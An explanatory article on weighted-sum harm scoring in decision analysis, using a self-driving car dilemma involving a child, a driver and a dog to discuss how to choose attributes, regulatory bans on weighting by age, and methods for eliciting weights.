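# Scoring outcomes by weighted harms: children, animals, drivers and the problem of a single moral score

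## Scoring an outcome as a weighted sum of harms

A weighted sum of harms is a single number for how bad an outcome is. An analyst lists the features of the outcome that matter ethically (harm to children, harm to animals, the death of a driver), measures how much of each the outcome contains, multiplies each amount by a weight for how much that kind of harm counts, and adds the results. The best option is the one with the lowest total. This kind of scoring is common in public decisions, though the sum often includes benefits as well as harms. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a British manual for officials, includes a comparison of possible sites for nuclear waste. Keeney's *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975) surveys cases ranging from airports and power plants to medical treatment.

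The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the weights is hard because somebody has to decide how many dogs' deaths are as bad as one driver's, and many people doubt that this question has an answer.

### The terms and the formula

An outcome is what happens or may happen if someone takes an option. Most options have uncertain results, so analysts often describe an outcome by its expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of killing one child is 0.10 expected deaths.

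A property is one ethically relevant feature of the outcome that gets its own score. Decision analysts usually call it an "attribute", and the term in the British manual is "criterion". Keeney defines an attribute as a measurement scale for how far an objective has been met, so "harm to children" doesn't qualify until someone decides what to count, such as deaths, serious injuries or years of life lost.

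The score is the amount of a property that an outcome contains, measured on a scale the analyst chooses. The weight is how much one unit of that property counts in the total. The ratio of two weights gives a trade-off rate, which is the amount of one harm that someone judges to be as bad as one unit of another. If a child's death has a weight of 1.5 and a driver's death has a weight of 1, two children's deaths are as bad as three drivers' deaths.

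In symbols:

U(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(xᵢ) = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ)

Here x is the outcome, a list of levels x₁ to xₙ, one for each property. The function uᵢ turns the raw level of property i into a score, and wᵢ is that property's weight. In most textbooks U stands for utility and is maximised, but if U stands for total harm, it should be minimised.

The simplest choice for the functions uᵢ leaves each level of harm as it is, so that ten deaths score ten times as much as one. A scale for pain might instead give the step from moderate to severe a bigger score than the step from none to mild. The trade-off rate between two harms is the ratio of their weights when scores are straight-line, but it changes with the levels of harm when scores are curved. Keeney's rule for uncertain cases, which follows from the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to compare options by the expected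 value of U. If the scores are straight-line, an analyst can put expected deaths directly into the formula. If they are curved, the analyst has to score every possible result separately and then average the scores.

Only the ratios between weights matter. Doubling all of them doubles every total and leaves the ranking alone, so an analyst is free to pick one harm as the unit and express the rest in terms of it. And a weight means nothing apart from its unit of measurement: a weight of 0.02 per dog is a weight of 2 per hundred dogs. (In Keeney's own version every uᵢ runs from 0 to 1, so his weights depend on how far the options differ as well as on importance; these are close kin of what analysts call swing weights.)

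### Where the idea comes from

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the oldest well-known version in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He took the interest of a community to be the sum of its members' interests, and an action to be right when it adds more to their happiness than it takes away. The fourth chapter explains how to calculate this. For one person, the value of a pleasure or pain depends on how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it will come. To judge an act, the assessor also considers how likely its pleasures or pains are to be followed by more of the same kind, and how likely they are not to be followed by the opposite kind. The assessor then subtracts each affected person's total pain from their total pleasure and adds the results together.

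Bentham thought people should keep this procedure in mind when making moral judgements, and that a judgement becomes more exact the more closely it follows the procedure. He did not expect anyone to complete it before every judgement. *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013) argues that he was nonetheless serious about calculation, and that he knew a lawmaker can learn only indirectly what other people feel.

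Bentham's sum includes only pleasure and pain, measured by features such as intensity and duration. It has no separate entry for being a child or a dog. A child's death counts for more than a driver's only if it involves more pain or more lost pleasure, for the child or for others.

The idea that an act can have several independent morally relevant features owes more to the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) listed duties of fidelity (such as keeping promises), reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others, without claiming that the list was complete. He called them prima facie duties. Each counts for or against an act, and would determine whether the act was right if no other consideration applied. He held that the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.

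Ross's view is very nearly a weighted sum, but he could see no general rules for comparing how strict the duties are. He imagined a case in which keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. Ross thought the promise should be kept, although a much larger gap could justify breaking it. On his view, a promise therefore outweighs one extra unit of good but not a great many, and he would not put a figure on its weight. He compared the overall verdict to a judgement about a poem, which nobody deduces from a list of its beauties and defects.

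Ross did make some rough comparisons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains, he held that the duty not to harm people is weightier than the duty to do good, and that promises, debts of gratitude and the repair of past wrongs usually outweigh the general good. John Rawls found this insufficient, objecting in 1971 that a theory with several principles and no account of how to weigh them is "half a conception".

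Decision analysis offered a way to work out the trade-offs, at least for a particular person facing a particular choice. The standard work is *Decisions with multiple objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1976). According to the publisher's summary, it is about how a confused decision maker can systematically probe his own feelings and arrive at the trade-offs a choice requires. The field addressed harms from early on. For example, in *Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs*, Keeney (1975) worked through a dialogue that produced a function of eleven attributes, among them deaths, pollution, radioactive waste and the amount of electricity generated.

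Keeney and Raiffa's weights describe what a decision maker prefers, whereas Bentham and Ross were making claims about what is right. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the formula to reach ethical conclusions, because a callous decision maker who answers the questions honestly will end up with callous weights.

Software has drawn on all three traditions. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, describes an early program named Jeremy, which multiplied the user's estimates of an outcome's intensity, duration and probability. The same team then built W.D., which scored acts by how far they fulfilled or violated a set of duties and learned from cases that experts had judged. The Metric of Evil, a project with US Army funding, came closest to the formula above. It summed the evil of each consequence of an action, and its developers adjusted the weights until the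 results matched an expert panel's ratings.

### A worked example

Goodall argues that driving at any reasonable speed carries some risk, and that an automated car has to decide how much risk to accept and how to divide it among the people nearby. He quotes a profile of Google's self-driving car team in which the engineers wonder what the car should do about a cat, a deer or a child in the road.

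Take an invented case in that spirit. A car comes round a bend and there is a child in the road. The car has three options:

- A, brake in lane. The child has a 0.10 chance of dying.
- B, steer into the ditch. The driver has a 0.06 chance of dying, and the child is safe.
- C, steer onto the verge, where a dog is standing. The child's chance of dying is 0.02, the driver's is 0.01 and the dog's is 0.90.

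A driver's death has a weight of 1, a child's 1.5 and a dog's 0.02, so fifty dogs' deaths are as bad as one driver's. Like the probabilities, these weights are invented. Each cell in the table is an expected number of deaths multiplied by the weight for that kind of death.

| Option | Child (1.5) | Driver (1) | Dog (0.02) | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake | 0.150 | 0 | 0 | 0.150 |
| B: ditch | 0 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.060 |
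| C: verge | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.058 |

The verge scores best, but only by 0.002. The only gain from choosing it over the ditch is a 0.05 reduction in the driver's risk. Against that, the added risk to the child counts for 0.030 and the added risk to the dog for 0.018, a total of 0.048.

A small change in either weight reverses the result. If the child's weight stays at 1.5 and the dog's weight is d, the verge scores 0.04 + 0.9d. This exceeds the ditch's 0.06, making the ditch the better option, once d is above 0.02 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.022. Someone who thinks harming fifty dogs is as bad as harming one driver should therefore choose the verge, but should choose the ditch if the number is forty. If the dog's weight is instead kept at 0.02 and the child's weight is c, the verge scores 0.02c + 0.028, and the ditch becomes the better option once c is above 1.6.

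Both results are special cases of one condition. With the driver at 1, the verge beats the ditch exactly when

0.02c + 0.9d < 0.05

If dogs have no weight, the child's weight can rise to 2.5 before the ditch becomes the better option. The dog's weight can rise to 0.033, or thirty dogs to a driver, if a child's death counts the same as a driver's.

Braking (A) scores worse than the ditch whenever a child's death counts for more than 0.6 of a driver's, whatever weight a dog's death gets. So people who disagree sharply about the weights can still agree to rule out A, leaving only B and C to argue about.

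The ranking is as sensitive to the probabilities as it is to the weights. If the driver's chance of dying in the ditch were 0.057 instead of 0.06, the ditch would score best even with the same weights, and a car probably couldn't estimate its own crash risk to three decimal places. Keeney recommends varying both the probabilities and the preferences to see which of them the choice depends on. Anyone who does that with this example should report that A is clearly worst and that B and C are too close to separate.

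### What the method offers, and what it assumes

A weighted sum is useful mainly because it makes the judgements explicit. Someone who refuses to put a number on a dog's life still has to steer somewhere. A person who accepts every other figure in the example and picks the ditch either weights the dog above 0.022 or is moved by something that is not in the table. If the disagreement is about the dog's weight, people can argue about that one number and run the sum again without reopening everything else.

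Researchers can also check a set of weights against the judgement of the people it is meant to represent. Keeney describes a study by Douwe Yntema and Laura Klem in which twenty US Air Force pilots answered questions about how safe it is to land with different cloud ceilings, visibility and amounts of remaining fuel. The researchers used the answers to build a function for each pilot, more complicated than a plain weighted sum. They then showed the pilot forty pairs of situations, compared the pilot's choices with the ones the function implied, and found the match satisfactory. The pilots were experienced, though, and were judging something they did for a living, whereas few people have comparable practice at trading children's deaths against drivers'.

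The British manual asks analysts to state whose preferences the scores and weights represent, since they always represent somebody's. It also treats the final choice as a separate step from the analysis that produces the total, because no technique can include every judgement the decision needs.

A total is reliable only if the assumptions behind it hold. One is that the list of properties is right. The car example leaves out who imposes a risk on whom. Choosing the verge over the ditch makes the driver safer by putting the child in some danger, and many people would object to that even if it lowered the expected number of deaths. Another assumption is that someone can obtain the weights by a trustworthy procedure. Keeney thought that putting numbers on preferences was the weakest part of decision analysis, weaker than defining the problem or estimating the probabilities.

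The remaining assumption is that the harms add. Keeney treats the plain sum as one of several possible forms, correct only when the decision maker's preferences meet certain conditions. In the car example, adding up the row for the verge assumes that the dog's death makes the outcome worse by 0.02 whether the child lives or dies.

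## Choosing which harms to list

The car example started from a ready-made list of harms: the deaths of a child, a driver and a dog. In a real case somebody has to draw up the list, and their choices can settle the result before anyone discusses weights. Leaving a harm out gives it a weight of zero, however much people care about it, and including it twice makes it count for more than anyone intended.

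### Building a value tree

Analysts often draw up the list with a value tree, a diagram that divides a broad concern into narrower ones. To build one from the bottom up, the people making the decision first write down everything that worries them about the possible outcomes. For the car on the bend, the notes might include "child killed", "driver badly hurt", "dog in pain", "parents' grief", "car wrecked" and "going too fast". They then group related notes, give each group a heading, and see whether the headings fit under broader ones.

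Next they question the draft. Asking what a heading consists of leads down the tree and turns up harms that nobody wrote down at first, such as a serious injury to the child. Asking why a note matters leads up the tree and removes some of the notes. Going too fast matters here because it makes deaths and injuries more likely, and those are already on the list. The result might look like this:

| Harm from the crash | Properties to score |
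|---|---|
| Harm to people | Deaths, serious injuries, relatives' grief |
| Harm to animals | Deaths, suffering |
| Damage to property | Cost of repairs |

Only the right-hand column goes into the weighted sum. The headings on the left group the items, and scoring both "harm to people" and "deaths" would count the deaths twice.

### Testing the list

A list should be complete, free of overlap, measurable and morally admissible.

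A list of harms is incomplete if two outcomes could score the same on every listed property and someone would still care which of them happened. The list in the car example is incomplete for anyone who cares who imposes a risk on whom. A list can leave out harms that are the same under every option, since they add the same amount to each total.

The difficulty of measuring harms is a reason to keep the list short. Each harm added needs a scale and an estimate, and a dog's pain or a mother's grief has no obvious unit. Analysts often use a proxy instead, such as the number of dogs killed. What can be measured also depends on who is measuring. A hospital has records of its patients' ages and diagnoses, whereas a car's camera can be used to estimate roughly how tall someone is.

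A property can pass these tests and still be morally wrong to count. The victims' race may be easy to record, and some people may care about it, but it should not affect the total, whereas it is much harder to decide whether age should.

Overlap is the easiest fault to commit by accident. Suppose a list contains both "all deaths", with a weight of 1, and "deaths of children", with a weight of 1.5. Whoever chose the 1.5 meant that a child's death is half as bad again as an adult's. But a child's death falls under both entries, so if a adults and c children die, the total is

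1 × (a + c) + 1.5 × c = a + 2.5c

In the car example, this mistake changes the decision. The child's 0.02 chance of dying on the verge counts for 0.050 instead of 0.030, which raises the verge's total from 0.058 to 0.078. The ditch stays at 0.060 and becomes the best option, even though nobody's views have changed.

There are two repairs. One is to replace "all deaths" with "deaths of adults", so that no death falls under both entries. The other is to keep both entries and cut the weight on children's deaths to 0.5, as a supplement. The totals come out the same, but separate entries are safer, because people who have to weight "deaths of children" will naturally think of the whole death and not of a supplement. (Even without any overlap, people tend to give a harm more total weight when a list splits it into several entries.)

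Overlaps are harder to notice when the entries have different names. If a list includes parents' grief, and a child's death also gets a weight of 1.5 because of the grief it causes, the score includes that grief twice. Readers can't detect this unless they know what the extra 0.5 was for.

### What "harm to children" stands for

People have at least five reasons for treating a child's death as especially bad:

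- The child loses more years of life.
- The child has not yet had a fair share of life. In medical ethics this is the "fair innings" argument, on which everyone has a claim to a certain number of years and a weaker claim to help after that.
- The child is vulnerable and less able to get out of the way.
- The child is innocent, in the sense of having done nothing to create the danger.
- Other people, above all the parents, will grieve.

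Surveys often fail to separate the reasons for favouring children. In the Moral Machine, a large online experiment, people chose whom a self-driving car should spare, and age was one of the features that varied. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, object that the results don't show whether people favoured children because of vulnerability or fair innings.

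The difference matters because the reasons lead to different verdicts. In two invented cases, a car's brakes have failed and it will kill one of two people. In the first, both are crossing on a green light. One is a nine-year-old with an illness that will kill her within a year, and the other is a healthy 35-year-old with two small children. In the second, a healthy 14-year-old has run into the road on a dare, and a 70-year-old with a walking frame is crossing on green. In both cases, the two people's families would grieve equally.

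| Reason | Sick child or healthy adult? | Teenager or 70-year-old? |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life lost | Spare the adult | Spare the teenager |
| Fair share of life | Spare the child | Spare the teenager |
| Vulnerability | Spare the child | Spare the 70-year-old |
| Innocence | No difference | Spare the 70-year-old |
| Others' grief | Probably spare the adult | No difference |

No two rows are the same. Someone who lists "harm to children" without choosing among these reasons will spare the nine-year-old and the teenager, which matches the fair-share argument, perhaps without having considered that argument.

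It is usually better to list the reason for giving children extra weight than to list children separately. If the reason is years of life lost, the list should have an entry for years, so that the weight doesn't drop suddenly at age 18. If a full life is 80 years, someone who dies at 17 loses 63 years and someone who dies at 18 loses 62. A list with a weight of 1.5 for children and 1 for adults treats the first death as 50% worse than the second. If the reason is innocence, the entry should depend on what people did. It can then favour a careful adult over a teenager who recklessly ran into the road, although most people would excuse a five-year-old who did the same.

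Vulnerability may not need its own entry. If it means that a child is less likely to jump clear or to survive the impact, it belongs in the probabilities. An analyst who raises both the child's chance of dying and the child's weight for this reason counts vulnerability twice. Only a separate moral claim, that people who can't protect themselves deserve more protection at equal risk, would justify a higher weight.

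Sometimes "child" has to be a proxy, because a car can estimate a pedestrian's height but not their prognosis. Whoever writes the list should at least know which reason "child" stands in for, so they can tell where the proxy will fail.

### Asking people which properties matter

Gros and colleagues tried to find out which considerations people think an automated car should take into account. They wanted a list of properties for a weighted sum, and they started from a tree that they adapted from biomedical ethics, where doctors have to decide who gets scarce treatment. The tree has five levels:

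| Level | Entries |
|---|---|
| 1. Part of the event | The person at risk (the "patient"), the car's action, the car itself |
| 2. Kind of consideration | Utility, fairness, cost |
| 3. Narrower kind | Harm, social utility, liability, fair opportunity, timeliness, financial cost |
| 4. Attribute | The ten that participants rated, such as physical harm and fair innings |
| 5. Concrete feature | Age, gender, disability, profession, family status, severity and type of injury |

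Age appears three times at the bottom of the tree, under vulnerability, social status and fair innings, so knowing that somebody responded to a pedestrian's age does not explain the response. The researchers therefore collected ratings at level 4.

The participants were 100 people from a university campus. The study covered 11 instances of the attributes: family status, gender, a child, a senior, disabilities, profession, the legality of the car's action, a lottery, the pedestrian's moral responsibility, the car's self-preservation and delay. Each instance had a critical scenario, where serious harm was likely, and a non-critical one from ordinary driving. In one critical scenario, an empty car with defective brakes approaches a crossing where a cashier and a lawyer are walking. After each scenario, participants rated how relevant every attribute was, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"),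 and explained their answers.

The table gives the mean scores. When several scenarios related to the same attribute, Gros and colleagues kept the highest mean because they wanted to know whether the attribute is ever relevant.

| Attribute | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Moral responsibility of the pedestrian | 3.11 | 2.89 |
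| Fair innings | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Lottery (choosing at random) | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Self-preservation of the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Gros and colleagues report significant differences between the two kinds of scenario for physical harm, psychological harm, legality and self-preservation. The explanations given by participants also helped with the puzzle about children, because they linked psychological harm mainly to the family a victim would leave behind, and vulnerability to being unable to move out of the way. The researchers conclude that fair innings is a separate reason, among others, that people protect children.

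That conclusion needs some caution because participants disagreed widely about fair innings. Their ratings for it had a standard deviation of 1.53 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.77 for physical harm. The participants were also all between 18 and 34, too young for the argument to count against them.

Only about half of the participants thought the list was complete. The most common suggestion was to add the car's surroundings, such as whether it is in a city or on an empty country road, and what a crash would do to them. Gros and colleagues responded by adding "environmental harm", which covers harm to animals, nature and property. They also added energy efficiency as a cost of running the car. So animals were added late and indirectly, through the researchers' interpretation of a suggestion about surroundings. Animals were missing at first because the researchers started from a framework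 for allocating treatment among human patients. The researchers report no relevance score for harm to animals.

### Why a relevance score is not a weight

Using these scores directly as weights in the formula would be a mistake. The 4.61 for physical harm is not a score for any particular amount of harm, and the 2.01 for self-preservation could refer to a scratched car or a wrecked one. The ratio of the two scores is about 2.3. If that were the trade-off rate between deaths and wrecked cars, destroying three cars would be worse than killing a person, which is surely not what the participants meant.

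The ratio also depends on the arbitrary choice of how to number the answers, so the scores can't serve as weights. If the same answers had run from 0 to 4, the scores would be 3.61 and 1.01, and the ratio would be about 3.6.

Fixed weights would also produce the difference between the two columns. Gros and colleagues suggest that the weights may have to change with how critical the situation is, since the car's self-preservation scored so much higher in ordinary driving. But suppose a wrecked car always counts for a thousandth of a death. If one option adds a 0.5 chance of killing someone, the car hardly matters. If an option on an ordinary trip adds a one-in-a-million chance of a death and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a wreck, the wreck contributes ten times as much to the total as the death. The car matters more on the ordinary trip because the risk to people is smaller, even though the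 weights are the same.

The ratings are still useful for selecting properties, because a high score is good evidence that people would miss the property if it were left out. A low score is weaker evidence that a property can be dropped, and Gros and colleagues chose not to remove any for scoring low. They note that their sample may be biased and that lawmakers should decide which properties to include.

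### Properties excluded on principle

Lawmakers and their advisers have excluded some properties, including age. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a commission appointed by Germany's transport minister, sets out twenty rules for automated vehicles. Under rule 9, "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" is "strictly prohibited" in unavoidable accidents.

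Rule 7 gives human life top priority and requires cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. Animals stay on the list because the members reasoned that they can suffer and so deserve protection. When no person is at risk, the members thought protecting highly developed animals should come before avoiding simple property damage. That is better than putting a dog and a statue under the same heading. The members had doubts about putting property last, since hitting a tanker could cause an oil spill, but they kept the rule because it was workable and would reduce harm in most cases. A value tree can handle the exception by listing any resulting injuries under harm to people.

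In the car example, rule 9 gives the child and the driver equal weight, and rule 7 removes the dog from the comparison. The verge then scores 0.03 and the ditch 0.06, so the verge is clearly better, whereas the invented weights gave almost a tie. However, rule 9 also forbids those who create a traffic risk from sacrificing people who had no part in it, and choosing the verge shifts some danger from the driver to the child. The Commission did not settle whether a 0.02 chance of death is a sacrifice, or whether a child standing in the road is uninvolved.

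The commission also did not fully settle whether the number of victims should count. Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The members could not agree about cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save. Rule 8 states that a decision between one human life and another depends too much on the situation to be standardised in advance.

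The usual argument for excluding age is based on human dignity. In TUM's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Commission member Christoph Lütge said that a car that must hit either a child or an older person should not decide by personal characteristics, because human dignity is inviolable.

The Ethics Commission's report also provides a basis for a more precise argument against weights that favour the young. The Commission held that programming a car to minimise victims could be justified if it reduced every road user's risk equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will suffer the side effects. Weights that favour the young fail that condition because they put older pedestrians at more risk than equal weights would, and older pedestrians know this in advance.

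A further worry is that anyone who counts age because of the years a victim stands to lose has the same reason to count illness, and will spare the healthy before the sick. Rule 9 prohibits counting either, since it lists physical constitution alongside age.

But equal weights are a moral choice too, because they count the loss of seventy years of life as no worse than the loss of five. They also go against a common view, since Gros and colleagues cite numerous experiments in which participants clearly tended to protect children. Age differs from gender because everyone who lives long enough has been both young and old, so a rule favouring the young could treat people equally over their whole lives. This argument is weaker for people who are already old when the rule begins, because the rule would disadvantage them and they would not have benefited from it when they were young.

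The arguments for exclusion are about what a car may do, not how bad the outcomes are. Someone can believe that a child's death is the greater loss and still not want a manufacturer to build that belief into a car. So an analyst who accepts rule 9 for vehicles still has to decide whether age belongs on a list used to judge outcomes after the fact or to divide a health budget.

Later laws have kept the exclusion. The Commission's report paved the way for Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving, the subject of *How to regulate moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars*. The act prohibits weighting lives by personal characteristics but, according to the law firm CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, does not explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments. EU Regulation 2022/1426 likewise requires that, where a risk to human life is unavoidable, the driving system must not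 provide for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation to add requirements for automated parking and left the ban unchanged.

The same EU regulation also says that a car's strategy for avoiding collisions should take account of road users' vulnerability. The two provisions are compatible, even though children are vulnerable largely because of their age, if vulnerability affects the estimated probability and severity of harm while each life has equal weight. The British government's draft safety principles, put out for consultation in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026), also concentrate on how cars drive. They call for consideration around children, older adults and disabled people who are more at risk, and for avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. A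 car can do much of this by slowing down near a school, without anyone having to decide how much a child's death should count.

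## Setting weights by asking people directly

Most people would agree that children matter more than dogs, but an analyst can't get a weight from that belief alone. It doesn't specify how much more children matter or which harms are being compared. The comparison could be between one child's death and one dog's, or between a small risk to a child and the near-certain death of a dog. Someone who accepts the weights in the car example should say that the child counts 75 times as much in the first comparison, and about eight times as much when the risks are those in the car example.

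### Weights and ranges

The weights in the car example are per death, but analysts often use swing weights instead. A swing weight is the weight given to moving a property from its worst level to its best level among the available options, so it depends on the range between those levels as well as on the property's importance. Weights per death can be converted to swing weights by multiplying each weight by the range of its property and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

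| Property | Weight per death | Range of risk | Weight × range | Swing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's death | 1.5 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.150 | 66% |
| Driver's death | 1 | 0 to 0.06 | 0.060 | 26% |
| Dog's death | 0.02 | 0 to 0.90 | 0.018 | 8% |

The dog's weight per death is 1/75 of the child's, but its swing weight is 12% of the child's, because the choice changes the dog's risk of death by 0.90 and the child's by only 0.10.

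Both sets of weights are correct, but they go with different scales. Weights per death multiply expected deaths, while swing weights multiply a score that runs from 0 at the property's best level to 1 at its worst. On the 0-to-1 scale, the verge scores 0.2 for the child, 0.17 for the driver and 1 for the dog. The weighted totals are 0.254 for the verge, 0.263 for the ditch and 0.658 for braking. These are the original totals divided by 0.228, so the ranking stays the same. Using either set of weights with the other scale is a mistake. For example, multiplying expected deaths by the swing weights would treat the deaths of eight dogs as about as bad as the death of one child.

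Many analysts nevertheless ask only about importance. Parnell and Trainor (2009) object in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* that importance weights have no mathematical definition, because the question used to set them is incomplete. When they taught systems engineering at the US military academy at West Point, students would say they understood swing weights but go back to plain importance when weighting something familiar.

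### Direct rating

The simplest method is to ask people to rate the importance of each property from 0 to 10, or to divide 100 points among the properties. The analyst then divides each answer by the total. If someone gives the child's death 10, the driver's 7 and the dog's 2, the weights are about 53%, 37% and 11%.

Like the relevance scores that Gros and colleagues collected, these answers aren't tied to a particular amount of harm. If the respondent was thinking of one death of each kind, a dog's death is a fifth as bad as a child's, and a driver's death is less bad than a child's. If the respondent was thinking of the risks in the example, the analyst has to divide each answer by its range, which makes a dog's death 1/45 as bad as a child's and a driver's death worse than a child's.

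Ward Edwards introduced SMART, a well-known version of direct rating, in 1977. In a 1994 passage that Parnell and Trainor quote, Edwards and a co-author called it "not intellectually acceptable" because it ignored the range. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, regard direct questions about importance as meaningless and refuse to answer them. Most people do answer them, so a fluent answer is no evidence that the respondent had a definite comparison in mind.

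### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the analyst describes an outcome in which every property is at its worst level. In the car example, the child has a 0.10 chance of dying, the driver 0.06 and the dog 0.90. The respondent chooses one of these risks to reduce to its best level, which here is zero. That improvement gets 100 points, and the respondent rates each of the other improvements against it.

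Someone who agrees with the weights in the table would give 100 points to removing the child's risk, 40 to removing the driver's and 12 to removing the dog's. These are 66%, 26% and 8% of the 152-point total. Dividing each number of points by its range instead gives 1,000, 667 and 13.3. Dividing these by 667, so that the driver's death counts as 1, gives the original weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.02.

The weak point is the numbers people choose. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, found that people tend to move away from the starting number in nearly even steps. If they start by giving 10 points to the least important of four properties, as in SMART, they might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. If they start by giving 100 to the most important, the same people might answer 100, 90, 80 and 70. The most important property then gets 29% of the weight instead of 50%, and the least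 important gets 21% instead of 7%. Pöyhönen concludes that the answers mostly show how people rank the properties.

That habit is a serious problem when harms are as unequal as these. A respondent who gives the child 100, the driver 90 and the dog 80 keeps the same order as before. But the implied weight of a dog's death is now 0.059 of a driver's, so 17 dogs count as much as one driver, and the car should choose the ditch.

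When several people must agree on weights, Parnell and Trainor recommend that each person divide 100 points with both importance and range in mind. Those with unusual answers explain them, and the group votes again until it agrees on an order. Everyone then gives new weights that respect the order, and the group averages them. Remaining disagreements are recorded so that the analyst can test whether they affect the result.

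Parnell and Trainor also devised a grid for recording the reasons behind the weights, with importance along the top and range down the side. They give rules for the easy cases; for example, a property that is more important than another and has a larger range must have a higher weight. But their rules don't determine how to rank a very important property with a small range against an unimportant one with a large range, which is the comparison between the child and the dog.

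### Trade-off questions

A trade-off question asks for the point at which two outcomes are equally bad. For example, in one outcome the dog has a 0.90 chance of dying and the driver is safe. In the other, the dog is safe and the driver has some chance of dying. How high would the driver's chance of dying have to be for the outcomes to be equally bad?

If the answer is 0.018, then 0.90 × the dog's weight = 0.018 × the driver's weight, so a dog's death counts for 0.02 of a driver's. A similar question compares a 0.06 risk to the driver with some risk to the child. An answer of 0.04 gives the child a weight of 0.06 ÷ 0.04 = 1.5. Two questions are enough to set all three weights without asking anyone to define "important".

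These questions are hard to answer precisely, and in the car example a small difference in the answer changes which option is better. If the respondent answers 0.018 to the question about the dog, the verge is better, but at 0.021 the ditch is. Few people could say with confidence which of those two numbers was their real view.

Asking about numbers of animals avoids small probabilities, but people's answers may not reflect the numbers. Morton and Fasolo describe studies in which people were willing to pay similar amounts to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 wildfowl. They suggest that people answer based on their feelings, and that these feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of birds. Someone who feels much the same about 20 dogs' deaths as about 200 could give either number when asked how many dogs' deaths are as bad as one driver's. The car would go into the ditch if the answer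 were 20, but onto the verge if it were 200.

The choice of reference property also affects the weights. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, had 336 participants weight three properties of an apartment. They expected that comparing everything with the most important property would raise the weights of the most and least important ones and lower the weight of the one in between, and that using the least important as the reference would do the opposite. They found a significant bias from the choice of reference, which was smaller when they used both references. In the car example, the property in between is the driver's death.

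### Pairwise comparison

In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular method developed by Thomas Saaty, people compare properties two at a time. They say which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 ("equally important") to 9 ("extremely more important"). The analyst then combines the answers into one set of weights. With three properties, the analyst can calculate each weight by multiplying that property's two ratios against the others, taking the cube root, and dividing by the sum of the three cube roots.

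Asking respondents to compare every pair checks whether their answers are consistent. If a respondent says the child counts three times as much as the driver, and the driver three times as much as the dog, they should also say the child counts nine times as much as the dog. Eight is close enough, but a respondent who answers two should reconsider their comparisons.

The method works for the car if the questions are about swings. The true ratios are 2.5, 3.3 and 8.3, which all fit on the scale. Rounding them to 3, 3 and 8 gives weights of 68%, 24% and 8%, almost the same as in the table.

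The method fails if the questions are about deaths, because the highest answer is 9, so nobody can say that a child's death is 75 times as bad as a dog's. Suppose a respondent rates the child's death at 2 against the driver's, and both at 9 against the dog's. The calculation then makes seven dogs' deaths as bad as one driver's. With those weights, the verge is the worst of the three options, worse even than braking, although the respondent gave the dog the lowest rating available.

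Replacing numbers with words does not help much. The phrase "strongly more important" stands for a ratio of 5 on the usual scale and 2.33 on an alternative scale that Pöyhönen compared with it. People chose the phrase for 22% of comparisons on the usual scale and 18% on the alternative, so they were paying little attention to the ratio.

### Neglect of range

Weights for scores that run from worst to best should change whenever the ranges change. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights too little, whether they stated the ratios directly or the researchers derived the weights by regression. The shortfall was smaller with regression.

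Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods of setting weights in two experiments. Weights from direct ratings did not change with the range of values an attribute could take. Weights from the swing method and trade-off questions did, but less than they should have.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects measurements of this shortfall on an index where 0 means people did not adjust their weights at all and 1 means they adjusted them fully. Fischer's direct ratings scored 0.12, the swing weights 0.62 and the trade-off answers between 0.63 and 0.78. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results averaged 0.34.

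A variation on the car example shows the damage this can do. Suppose the analyst removes braking because everyone agrees it is the worst option. The child's risk now ranges only from 0 to 0.02 and the driver's from 0.01 to 0.06. The weights per death stay the same, but the swing weights change greatly.

| Property | Swing weight with braking | Swing weight without braking |
|---|---|---|
| Child's death | 66% | 31% |
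| Driver's death | 26% | 51% |
| Dog's death | 8% | 18% |

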